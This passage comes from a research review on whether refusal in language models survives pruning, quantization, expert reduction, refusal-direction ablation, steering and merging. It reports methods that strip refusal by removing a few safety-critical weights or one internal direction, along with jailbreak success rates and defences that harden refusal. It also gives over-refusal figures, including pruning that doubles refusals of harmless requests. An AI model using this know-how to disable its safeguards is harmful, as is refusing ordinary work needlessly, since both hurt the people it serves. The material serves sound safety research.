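A non-exhaustive search found no study that removed whole layers from a model of 7 billion parameters or more, healed it and then measured refusal. Larger models might have more redundant layers, or healing might work differently in them. The small-model results also rely on a single method of choosing layers. *No Free Swap* (2026) compared Block Influence with a score based on how well layers can replace one another. The two scores gave similar results for the outermost layers, but their rankings of the removable middle layers were almost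 unrelated (rank correlation 0.14). Dhoka and colleagues removed only layers between the first and last, so another method might have removed different layers and damaged refusal more or less.

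## Does refusal survive the removal of weights, neurons or experts?

Removing weights, neurons or experts usually weakens refusal, but the loss varies widely. Llama-3.1-8B refused 87% of misuse requests before pruning and between 60% and 80% after half its weights were removed, depending on the pruning method. In some tests, pruned models scored as safer than the originals. A few of these gains look real, but others come from judges that count broken text as safe.

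### How developers choose what to remove

The oldest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. But a weight's effect also depends on the size of the input it multiplies. A small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on an input that is nearly always zero. Wanda, a popular method, therefore multiplies the two:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert$$

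Here *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight from input *j* to neuron *i*. The second factor measures how large input *j* was over a calibration text. It is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values across all tokens. The developer then removes the weights with the lowest scores.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs and the developer must cut one. Input A carries a common feature of ordinary text and has a weight of 0.3. Input B responds mainly to harmful requests and has a weight of 0.9.

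| Calibration text | Values of A | Values of B | Score of A | Score of B | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two everyday tokens | 3, 4 | 0, 1 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | B |
| The same, plus two tokens from harmful requests | 3, 4, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | A |

When Wanda is calibrated on everyday text alone, it removes the connection that responds to harmful requests. Adding two tokens to the calibration text is enough for Wanda to keep it. Magnitude pruning would have kept the connection in both cases, because it compares only the sizes of the weights, and 0.9 is larger than 0.3.

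SparseGPT goes further and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each one it removes. Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, set out the mathematics. Let *H* = *XX*ᵀ + λ*I*, where *X* holds the calibration inputs and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Changing a neuron's weights by Δ*w* disturbs its calibration outputs by about ½Δ*w*ᵀ*H*Δ*w*. The method looks for the smallest disturbance that sets weight *w*ₚ to zero. The answer, and its cost, are

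$$\Delta w = -\frac{w_p}{[H^{-1}]_{pp}}\, H^{-1} e_p, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{w_p^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{pp}}$$

where *e*ₚ is a vector with 1 in position *p* and 0 elsewhere. SparseGPT removes the weights with the lowest cost.

When SparseGPT deletes a weight, it can adjust the remaining weights to compensate, but this only works for inputs that behave as they did in the calibration text. For example, a neuron might have weights 0.4 and 0.6 and two inputs that are always equal in the calibration text. When both inputs are 2, the neuron outputs 2. SparseGPT can delete the first weight and raise the second to almost exactly 1.0, which keeps the output at about 2. But if a harmful request produces inputs of 3 and 0, the original neuron outputs 1.2 and the pruned one outputs 0.

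The choice of calibration text can have large effects. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) used SparseGPT to prune half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights. The pruned model scored 36.9% on school-level maths problems when the calibration text was the default web text, and 55.0% when it was made of reasoning problems. They tried this only for reasoning, so it is still an open question whether harmful requests in the calibration text would also protect refusal.

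### Scattered, patterned and structured removal

Wanda and SparseGPT can remove weights from anywhere in a matrix. This scattered removal allows the freest choice of weights, but ordinary hardware gains little from irregularly placed zeros. Patterned removal follows a rule that some chips can exploit. The usual rule, 2:4, removes two weights from every group of four. Structured removal takes out whole neurons, attention heads, experts or layers, so the matrices become smaller.

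The pattern of pruning affects both speed and accuracy, even when the same share of weights is removed. Von Rad and colleagues tested scattered and 2:4 pruning, each removing half the weights. With Wanda, scattered pruning made Llama-3.1-8B only 2% faster, while 2:4 pruning made it 72% faster. But 2:4 pruning must remove two weights from every group of four, even if all four are important. The model's MMLU score fell from 61.4% to 40.6% with scattered pruning and to 27.6% with 2:4 pruning, little better than guessing.

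### Early signs that pruning could help

*Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) suggested that some pruning might make models safer. The study used Wanda to prune LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, and tested them on 225 harmful tasks in five categories. Moderate pruning increased resistance to jailbreaks and left standard benchmark scores intact. Models that were safer to begin with gained more. The study also found that the pruned models had sharper attention and were more sensitive to the artificial wording of jailbreaks.

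Other work from that year was less encouraging. Proskurina and colleagues describe two audits that measured more than accuracy. Hong and colleagues set up a public leaderboard, Decoding Compressed Trust, that also scores compressed models on toxicity and fairness. Xu and colleagues found that fairness declined as the share of removed weights rose. Neither finding is about refusal, so they don't directly contradict the jailbreak result.

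### Pruning compared with quantization and distillation

Von Rad and colleagues made a much broader comparison, testing seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Besides pruning and quantization, they included distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The distilled model in the table, Minitron-Width, is a narrower version of Llama further trained by distillation.

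"Misuse refusal" is the score on requests that a model should decline. The overall safety score for each version is relative to its parent, which is set to 100.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | Maths | Misuse refusal | Overall safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.4% | 76.8% | 87.0% | 100 |
| Wanda, scattered half | 40.6% | 19.5% | 77.9% | 100.7 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 27.6% | 4.4% | 59.5% | 95.7 |
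| SparseGPT, scattered half | 48.3% | 36.9% | 80.1% | 100.9 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 28.3% | 9.3% | 68.3% | 99.1 |
| 4-bit quantization (AWQ) | 61.2% | 73.3% | 87.1% | 98.0 |
| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ) | 61.4% | 71.6% | 88.7% | 84.4 |
| Distillation (Minitron-Width) | 58.0% | 51.6% | 35.6% | 84.2 |

The overall score hides most of the damage. It averages three ratios of the modified model's score to its parent's: one for resisting jailbreaks, one for handling harmless prompts that look dangerous, and one for misuse refusal. For Wanda with the 2:4 pattern, the sum is

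$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{90.97}{86.97} + \frac{65.00}{57.00} + \frac{59.54}{86.97}\right) \approx \frac{1.046 + 1.140 + 0.685}{3} \approx 0.957$$

Misuse refusal has fallen by nearly a third, but gains on the other two measures cancel most of the loss.

The jailbreak figure is also unreliable. The automatic judge agreed with human labels on only eight of 13 sampled jailbreak answers. Several jailbreak scores are identical to two decimal places in different models, which is unlikely to be chance with 1,300 prompts. GPTQ's low overall score comes almost entirely from this measure. The misuse scores are more trustworthy because the judge agreed with the human labels on all 13 sampled answers, although 13 is a small sample.

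von Rad and colleagues conclude that retained ability doesn't predict retained safety. Across 17 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between the two was −0.04. The safety side of that correlation includes the doubtful jailbreak scores, so the single rows are better evidence. Minitron-Width kept nearly all of its MMLU score and lost more than half of its misuse refusal. As with healing after layer removal, the training data may have contained too few refusals.

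Qwen-2.5-7B retained more of its misuse refusal, which fell from 91.0% to between 79% and 86% in the four pruned versions and stayed at 88% or higher after quantization. Results for one model family therefore don't reliably predict results for another.

### Real refusal or broken text?

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) pruned LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which takes both images and text, and tested it on a new benchmark of 420 pairs of harmful and harmless inputs. Some harmful requests were in the text, some in the image, and some written as words inside the image. The researchers graded answers for coherence as well as safety, so that unreadable answers would not pass as safe.

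The first three columns of figures come from the study. The last one, calculated from them, leaves out the broken answers.

| Version | Real refusal | Broken text | Harmful help | Refusals among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39% |
| Wanda, 10% removed | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 38% |
| Wanda, 20% removed | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 36% |
| Wanda, 30% removed | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 33% |
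| Wanda, 50% removed | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 28% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 35% |

After half the model's weights were removed, real refusals fell by almost half and more than a fifth of the answers made no sense. The model also gave harmful help less often than its parent did, so measuring only harm would show an improvement of about five points.

Elluru and colleagues describe a sharp transition between 30% and 50% pruning, but most of it comes from answers becoming unreadable. Among readable answers, the share of refusals declines fairly steadily, from 39% to 33% to 28%. These figures don't show how many of the unreadable answers would otherwise have been refusals. The drops at 10% and 20% pruning are small for a test of this size. The unpruned model was also weak at refusing, so a model with stronger safety training could follow a different curve.

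In the same study, the image-processing parts of two smaller models still relied on mostly the same components after pruning with Wanda, but the directions that represented particular features had often rotated. The average cosine similarity between a feature's direction before and after pruning was 0.10 in one model and 0.47 in the other, compared with about 0.7 in both after quantization. Wanda limits the error in each layer separately, and nothing in its score preserves the computation of the whole network. The study didn't measure whether refusal features in the language part rotate in the same way. If they do, a probe or steering vector built for the parent model could fail on the pruned one.

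Differences in prompts probably explain some of the conflict with the 2024 result. Hasan and colleagues tested jailbreaks, many of which are elaborate instructions that work only if the model follows them. In the tests by von Rad and colleagues, Llama's score for following instructions fell from 28.3% to 20.7% after scattered Wanda pruning. A model with this weakness could resist a complicated jailbreak because it no longer follows the instructions, and still answer a larger number of blunt requests than the unpruned model. This is an inference, since neither study tested the link. The amount of pruning also differed, and "moderate" pruning of a strongly safety-trained model is the most favourable case.

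### Protecting refusal while pruning

If ordinary pruning removes parts of a network that refusal depends on, a developer can try to exempt those parts from pruning. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) did this in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*. Dynamic pruning keeps all the weights in storage but skips some of them for each batch of prompts. It skips channels, which are single entries of the vectors inside a layer. In the feed-forward part, these are the neurons.

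The method first records how active each channel is on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. When new prompts arrive, a quick trial run through a few layers measures the channels' activity again. The method compares this pattern with the two recorded ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the new pattern is closer to the harmful one, the method keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts. Otherwise it keeps the channels that seem most useful for the text at hand. The inequality printed in the paper for this comparison is reversed, apparently by mistake.

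At a pruning ratio of 0.3, the method raised refusal of jailbreak prompts, in the best case, from 38% under unprotected dynamic pruning to 57%. Patel and colleagues also report a false acceptance rate, which is how often the pruned model fails to refuse, judged against the unpruned model's behaviour. For Llama-2-7B-chat, their text gives a rate of 0.216 with protection and 0.353 without, while their table gives 0.254 and 0.313 for what seems to be the same comparison. The rate is lower with protection in both, by about 14 percentage points in the text and six in the table.

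The paper gives no separate figure for over-refusal. Overall agreement with the unpruned model rose from 62.4% to 74.1% in the table, which suggests that the protected model doesn't simply refuse more of everything, although about a quarter of its decisions still differed from the unpruned model's. Because the method keeps extra channels whenever a prompt resembles a harmful one, a developer should check for new refusals of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

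Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, remove safety-critical neurons a few at a time during fine-tuning and retrain the model to refuse without them, so that refusal depends less on any small part of the network. The resulting models withstood pruning attacks much better.

### Pruning that targets unsafe outputs

Pruning can also be a way to add refusal. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, looked for the weights that contribute most to a model's harmful answers and removed them. They collected safe and unsafe answers from the model itself and calculated Wanda scores on the answers alone, ignoring the prompts. Each weight then received a ratio:

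$$I = \frac{S_{\text{unsafe}}}{S_{\text{safe}} + \varepsilon}$$

where *S* is the Wanda score on each set and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high ratio marks a weight that is much more active in unsafe answers. The weight's own size nearly cancels out, so the ratio mostly compares how active its input is in the two sets. The method removes a tenth of the weights from one component, rescores everything and repeats, until 3% of the model's weights are gone.

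For Mistral-7B, refusal of harmful requests from HarmBench rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. Refusal of harmless requests doubled:

| Model | Unsafe answers, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after | Usefulness out of 10, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

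The gap between Mistral-7B's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests still widened after pruning, from about 33 to 47 points, although the two kinds of request came from different test sets. The pruned model therefore got better at telling them apart, but it also became more cautious in general. Few users would want an assistant that refuses nearly half of such harmless requests. The two larger models seem to offer a better trade-off, with over-refusal up by eight points.

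Rescoring after each step was essential. When Si and colleagues removed 3% of Mistral-7B's weights in a single pass, unsafe answers fell only to 11.2%, and the usefulness score dropped sharply to 2.70. Removing weights in steps, with rescoring, also reduced the success rate of two jailbreaks, from 53.2% to 17.5% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which appends a string of text to the request, and from 54.0% to 21.8% for PAIR, which rewrites the request.

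This approach works only if the weights behind harmful answers are at least partly separate from those behind refusals. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found an overlap of only 0.02% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between the weights it identified as helping to produce harmful text and those it identified as suppressing it.

### Removing experts, or using fewer of them

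Developers can permanently delete some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, which saves memory, or merge similar ones. *REAP the Experts* (2025) compares the two approaches on multiple-choice accuracy, which provides little evidence about refusal. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses deletion to improve safety, by moving hazardous knowledge into particular experts and then removing them. In Qwen3.5, this cut the score on a test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 32.4%, while the MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. These scores measure what the model knows and don't show whether it still refuses.

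A milder change keeps every expert but sends each token to fewer of them. In popular software for running models, this takes one line in a settings file. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested this change on nine models. Their main comparison covered seven, each using about two thirds to three quarters of its usual number of experts per token. They put 472 harmful requests inside a jailbreak prompt that forbids apologies and disclaimers.

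The second column shows whether the model rescales the chosen experts' weights to add up to a fixed total.

| Model | Rescales weights | Experts per token | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | no | 4 → 3 | 46.6% | 65.0% |
| OLMoE | no | 8 → 6 | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | no | 6 → 4 | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | yes | 6 → 4 | 41.7% | 42.5% |
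| GPT-OSS-20B | yes | 4 → 3 | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Moonlight-16B | yes | 6 → 4 | 86.9% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | yes | 8 → 6 | 10.0% | 5.8% |

MMLU scores fell by at most 1.8 points, so an accuracy check would have missed the problem. Two human annotators confirmed a large rise in Qwen1.5-MoE's harmful compliance under the jailbreak, which was 13.6 points when they counted only clearly harmful answers. Without the jailbreak, the model's harmful compliance didn't change.

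Whether a model rescales the remaining experts' weights (second column) explains much of the pattern. Without rescaling, dropping an expert also removes its share of the weight, which weakens the feed-forward part's output, as in some upcycled models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested this by keeping all the experts and only shrinking their weights, and harmful compliance rose in all three affected models. When they removed experts but restored the lost weight, it rose only in Qwen1.5-MoE. Qwen3-30B, which does rescale, also became less safe when it used two experts instead of eight, but by then its accuracy had collapsed.

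Using fewer experts weakened refusal mostly at the start of the answer. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 answers that turned harmful already differed from the original at the first token. Using fewer experts had shifted the model's state along the refusal direction, towards where harmless requests lie. Moving the state back removed 97% of the first token's contribution to the increase in harmful answers in Qwen1.5-MoE, and 71% in OLMoE.

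This suggested running every expert on the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and using fewer only after that. With this remedy, the change in harmful compliance shrank to between −0.6 and +1.3 points in the three affected models, which kept at least 85% of the gain in speed when handling eight requests at once. On 889 new requests, harmful compliance still rose by 0.6 to 2.6 points.

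The remedy depends on the model starting its refusal in the first few words. A jailbreak that dictates how the answer begins can delay that refusal. One such prompt raised harmful compliance in Ling-lite-1.5 by 12.5 points with the remedy and 6.8 points without it.

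## How much of refusal sits in a few parts of the network?

Removing about 3% of the weights of a Llama-2 chat model can end nearly all its refusals. In many chat models, refusal also depends heavily on a single direction in the internal state. But researchers identify different "safety regions" when they use different sets of prompts, and in some experiments they find refusal spread widely through the network.

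If refusal depends on a small set of weights that do little else, changing those weights can remove it without lowering benchmark scores. By contrast, pruning half of a model's weights usually hurts maths as well as refusal, so a developer who runs benchmarks gets some warning. An attacker can search for the weights that refusal depends on, and although a developer is unlikely to change all of them and nothing else by accident, they could still change enough of them to weaken refusal.

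### Separating refusal from general ability

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried to find weights that contribute only to safety. This is hard because refusing takes general ability. To decline a request for five steps to commit fraud, a model has to understand that the user wants a list of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal, and write a coherent reply. Many of the weights that matter for refusing therefore also matter for other tasks.

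Each weight gets two scores, one from harmful requests paired with refusals and one from ordinary instructions paired with answers. Each score is an estimate of how much the model's prediction error would change if the weight were set to zero. Suppose weight A scores 9 for refusals and 8 for ordinary answers, and weight B scores 6 and 1. A matters more for refusal, but B belongs to the safety-critical region because removing it would do little harm to ordinary answers.

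They also analysed the weight matrices by rank. A weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one input pattern and produces output in one direction. The rank is the number of pieces (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter model). They looked for pieces that mattered for refusals and lay at right angles to those that mattered for ordinary answers.

Removing under 3% of the weights left the 7-billion-parameter model refusing almost none of 100 harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six language tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Guessing would score about 37.5%, since three of the tests offer two options and three offer four, so a fall to 50% would erase about two fifths of the model's margin over guessing. One edit that changed under 2.5% of the ranks left accuracy at 58%, while the model failed to refuse 71 of the 100 requests.

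But when Wei and colleagues skipped the separation and removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, whatever else those weights did, accuracy fell to about 35%, and the model stopped refusing because it could hardly do anything.

Freezing these weights during further training mostly failed to protect refusal, which suggests that refusal doesn't depend on them alone. After training on 50 everyday examples, the model failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests with nothing frozen and 85% with two thirds of its weights frozen, starting with those most important for safety. Freezing helped more with only ten examples, cutting the failures from 53% to 23%. Training probably builds new routes around the frozen weights.

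### One direction in the internal state

Arditi and colleagues (2024) introduced the refusal direction, which earlier sections used to test enlarged and looped models. They computed it by subtracting a model's average internal state on harmless requests from its average state on harmful ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) recounts their finding that, across 13 chat models, removing this direction suppressed refusal and adding it made the models refuse. Refusal therefore depends on the direction, which is also enough to trigger it.

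*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) repeats both tests on three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests no longer refused, direction removed | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 90.6% | 99.8% | 6.9% | 97.9% |
| 3B | 84.3% | 100.0% | 1.8% | 99.5% |
| 7B | 71.3% | 99.8% | 0.8% | 99.8% |

These figures count a response as a refusal if a stock refusal phrase appears in its first 12 tokens. A model that began to answer and refused later would count as not refusing. The table also doesn't show whether the answers were useful.

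The effect is weaker in some models. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), a 320-billion-parameter mixture of experts refused at least 92% of the prompts in six harmful test sets and 51% in a seventh. After a single-direction edit, it still refused between 8% and 48%, depending on the set. In two of the looped models described earlier, most refusals remained after the direction was removed.

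Young tested whether newer safety training helps models resist edits aimed at refusal directions, comparing five pairs of older and newer models on 972 harmful prompts, with a separate model as judge. After the edits, the newer models kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older ones. Only the increase in the OLMo family clearly exceeded the variation between runs. In Gemma, the newer model's advantage came from requests for malicious code and reversed on the public test sets. A claim that a new release resists such edits therefore needs evidence from that release, on more than one kind of prompt.

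### Different kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of prompt, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions with missing information and tasks the model can't perform. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles.

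Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The test set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each. Adding any one direction strongly made Gemma-2-9B refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. Depending on the direction, the refusals ranged from moral objections to terse expressions of confusion, but no direction made the model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

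Removing the directions revealed more of a difference. In Gemma, removing the direction for any single kind of prompt eliminated at most 14% of refusals of harmful prompts, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 81%. The gap was much smaller in Qwen-7B-Chat, where removing the most effective single direction eliminated 73.5% of refusals and removing the mixture direction eliminated 87.1%.

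A core shared by all the directions would explain both results. If each direction is the sum of a common part and an equally long part of its own, with all these parts at right angles to one another, then any two directions have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. Averaging many directions keeps the common part and cancels most of their own parts. Joad and colleagues found direct support for a shared core using sparse autoencoders, which break an internal state into many features, few of which are active at once. A small set of features recurred across the kinds of refusal, alongside a long tail of features tied to particular topics or styles.

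### Which weights carry refusal

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for the source of the refusal direction in a model's internal state. They took pairs of models with the same architecture, one with safety training and one without, and copied selected weights from the first into the second. Their larger test used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered, plus 100 harmless prompts to measure over-refusal.

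| Weights transplanted | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All feed-forward weights | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| Feed-forward weights of layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |

Feed-forward weights accounted for far more refusals than attention weights. These models have several times as many feed-forward weights, which may explain part of the difference. The two also did more together than the sum of their separate effects. The attention and feed-forward transplants produced at most 69 refusals between them, while the complete safety-trained model refused all 100 prompts, so at least 31 refusals needed a combination of parts.

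These results only partly support the claim that refusal sits in the middle layers. Layers 8 to 11 were the most effective group of four in a model with 28 layers, but they produced only 13 refusals out of 100. In the second pair of models, the same layers alone never produced more than two refusals in 30. Adding more safety-trained weights did not always help either. Six groups of feed-forward layers gave 64 refusals, and adding the seventh and last group reduced the number to 61 while over-refusal rose from 23 to 33.

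### Evidence that refusal is spread out

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether methods for locating safety-critical weights find the same weights when the prompts change. They ran each method with ten different sets of harmful prompts, then measured overlap by dividing the number of weights in all ten resulting regions by the number in at least one. Identical regions would have an overlap of 1. With the scoring method that Wei and colleagues had used, the overlap for Llama-2-7B-chat was 0.29 to 0.42, and it fell to 0.17 to 0.24 after the removal of weights that also mattered for ordinary answers. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable region.

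This measure is harsh, though, because each set of prompts adds its own stray weights to the denominator. Suppose the ten regions are equally large, and each consists of a core common to all ten, making up a share *c* of the region, plus weights that no other region contains. The score is then

$$\frac{c}{c + 10(1-c)}$$

With *c* at 0.71, the score is about 0.2. If smaller groups of regions also share weights, the same score implies a smaller core, possibly as little as 20% of each region. The results therefore rule out a single fixed region but are consistent with a substantial common core.

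Other work suggests that safety is entangled with the rest of the network. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the parts of a model's weight changes that most affected safety also strongly affected usefulness. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) found that switching off the attention heads most closely linked to safety hardly reduced refusal, because the rest of the network compensated. Such compensation is common and is called self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that the way researchers switch a part off can also change which behaviour looks localised.

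Both sets of findings can be true, because many parts of a network can contribute to a signal along a single direction. For example, suppose ten parts each add 1 to the state along the refusal direction, and the model refuses when the total reaches 6. Switching off any three leaves 7, so the model still refuses. Removing the direction takes the total to 0, so it doesn't. If different prompts activate different parts, searches that use different sets of prompts will also find different weights.

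The 3% region is also spread thinly through the whole network, because Wei and colleagues selected candidates row by row within each matrix. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it contains about 200 million weights, and removing them can weaken every source of the signal at once. A part of the network can also be necessary for refusal without being sufficient for it, which is why deleting a few weights can end refusal but transplanting a few doesn't create it.

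### Edits made for other reasons

Developers edit models to correct facts, remove knowledge, or change their style. These edits can affect refusal as a side effect, but the evidence varies a lot in quality.

The evidence is thinnest for fact correction. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reports that a few dozen edits could compromise the safety of Llama2-7B under most editing methods. The tests covered common falsehoods and toxic language, so they are weak evidence about refusal. Many methods also scored better after 100 edits, but the paper attributes this to severe disruption of the model's knowledge. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which editing a small number of responses weakened safety more broadly, but its subject is deliberate misuse. Few studies have tested whether correcting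 a few dates or names harms refusal.

Unlearning is further training that makes a model lose a chosen behaviour or piece of knowledge. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used it to make Mistral and Qwen models stop refusing requests about one topic. Refusal also fell on other topics. For example, unlearning refusals in a general safety category lowered refusal on cybersecurity and bias. Further training restored much, but not all, of the lost refusal. The spread across topics is consistent with different kinds of refusal sharing a core. It doesn't show that unlearning dangerous knowledge, the more common aim, has the same effect.

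The clearest measurements concern steering vectors, which don't change a model's weights but can affect its output as much as an edit. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built one vector to reduce needless refusals and another to make models write in JSON, a structured data format. They used only harmless data for both, then tested three chat models on 400 harmful requests.

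The first vector lowered over-refusal in Llama-3-8B from 2% to 0% but raised harmful compliance from 2% to 38.5%. This is a bad trade but not a surprising one, since the vector was the reverse of a direction separating refusals from compliance. The JSON result is more worrying because formatting has no obvious connection to safety. In Llama-2-7B, valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% of outputs, and harmful compliance rose from 0% to 11.5%.

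Xiong and colleagues explain this with a simple model of refusal. Suppose the model refuses when a score *w* · *h* is high enough, where *h* is its state and *w* is a list of weights. Adding a steering vector *v* at strength α changes the score to

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

Refusal is unaffected only if *v* is at right angles to *w*, and there is no particular reason to expect this of a vector built without regard to safety. The largest changes in the steered models' probabilities came in the first few tokens of a response, where a model usually starts to refuse or help. In a preliminary test, including harmful prompts in the data used to build the vector reduced the damage.

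### Safety training that withstands targeted edits

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether building safety into pretraining makes it harder to remove. They used versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 that had been pretrained on different data. The safety measures included filtering out unsafe text, rewriting unsafe passages as educational ones, tagging harmful material, and adding examples of refusal. They compared these versions and four other open models with copies whose refusal direction they had suppressed, for a total of 20 systems. They gave each system 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

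The version that combined all the measures held up best and still refused most harmful prompts after the edit. Versions with rewritten text plus either tags or refusal examples also held up fairly well. The version with only filtering and rewriting had the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts before the edit but lost many of those refusals afterwards, so a high initial refusal rate did not reliably show that refusals would survive the edit.

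Agnihotri and colleagues also call training on refusals alone fragile, but none of their SmolLM2 versions was trained that way, since the refusal examples were always combined with rewritten text. With only 50 harmful prompts per system, the margin of error can reach 14 percentage points. Among the larger open models, Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell the most and Qwen3's did not fall, but those models differ in much more than their safety data.

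Fine-tuning can also help. Young describes a method that trains models to give longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over more tokens. Edits that lowered refusal by 70–80 points in ordinary models lowered it by at most 10 points in models trained this way. Defences designed against malicious fine-tuning did badly on the same kind of test. On Llama-3.1-8B, a persistent attacker succeeded 79–98% of the time against these defences, compared with 99% without any defence.

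### Spreading refusal over more of the network

*Addition by Subtraction*, the November 2026 method introduced in the previous section, retrains a model to refuse without its safety-critical neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko pick the neurons that respond most differently to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. They then train the model on pairs of better and worse answers while switching these neurons off in stages, starting with the most important. At the end they restore all of them, so the finished model has both its original safety neurons and what the rest of the network has learned.

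The training set has only 1,000 safety examples and 1,000 harmless ones. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko attacked each model before and after the treatment and scored its answers to 313 harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or useless text) to 1 (specific, convincing help). The neuron-removal score uses the worst answer to each request over five rounds of attack.

| Model | Harm score, neurons removed | Harm score, refusal direction removed | Over-refusal | Change in MMLU (points) |
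|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 2% → 4% | −1.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 5% → 1% | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 4% → 4% | −3.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 3% → 1% | +0.7 |

The protection against removing the refusal direction is the more persuasive result, because the training never involved that attack. Tripling the rounds of neuron removal raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. A score of 0 can mean useless text as well as a refusal, so these figures show that the attacked models helped less with harmful requests, but not how often they still refused.

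Part of the gain came from the extra safety training. On Gemma, the same training with no neurons switched off lowered the neuron-removal score from 0.71 to 0.52, and switching off random neurons gave 0.50. Switching off all the safety neurons at the start gave 0.38, compared with 0.23 for the gradual method. The choice of neurons and the gradual switching-off both seem to matter, though this comparison covers only the smallest model.

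The side effects look modest, with most scores on standard benchmarks changing by less than four points. The test may understate over-refusal, because it used 100 harmless prompts from XSTest and the training data included the other 150. A rival defence called Deep Refusal protected Llama-3-8B nearly as well against removal of the refusal direction, but the model then refused 48% of the same harmless prompts.

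Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude malicious fine-tuning from their study, and the largest model they treated has 8 billion parameters. All their attacks on the network target parts chosen for their role in refusal. Ordinary pruning removes far more parts, chosen for other reasons, so a developer who wants to harden a model before compressing it would still have to measure whether the treatment helps.

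## Does refusal survive merging?

Refusal usually survives merging if all the models have it, but it usually weakens if one of them has lost it. Merging Llama-3.1-8B with a model altered to stop refusing raised its compliance with harmful requests from 17% to as much as 54%. Merging can also restore refusal. Averaging one fine-tuned model with its safety-trained parent cut compliance with harmful requests from 39% to 4%, with no measured loss of its new skill.

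### How merging works

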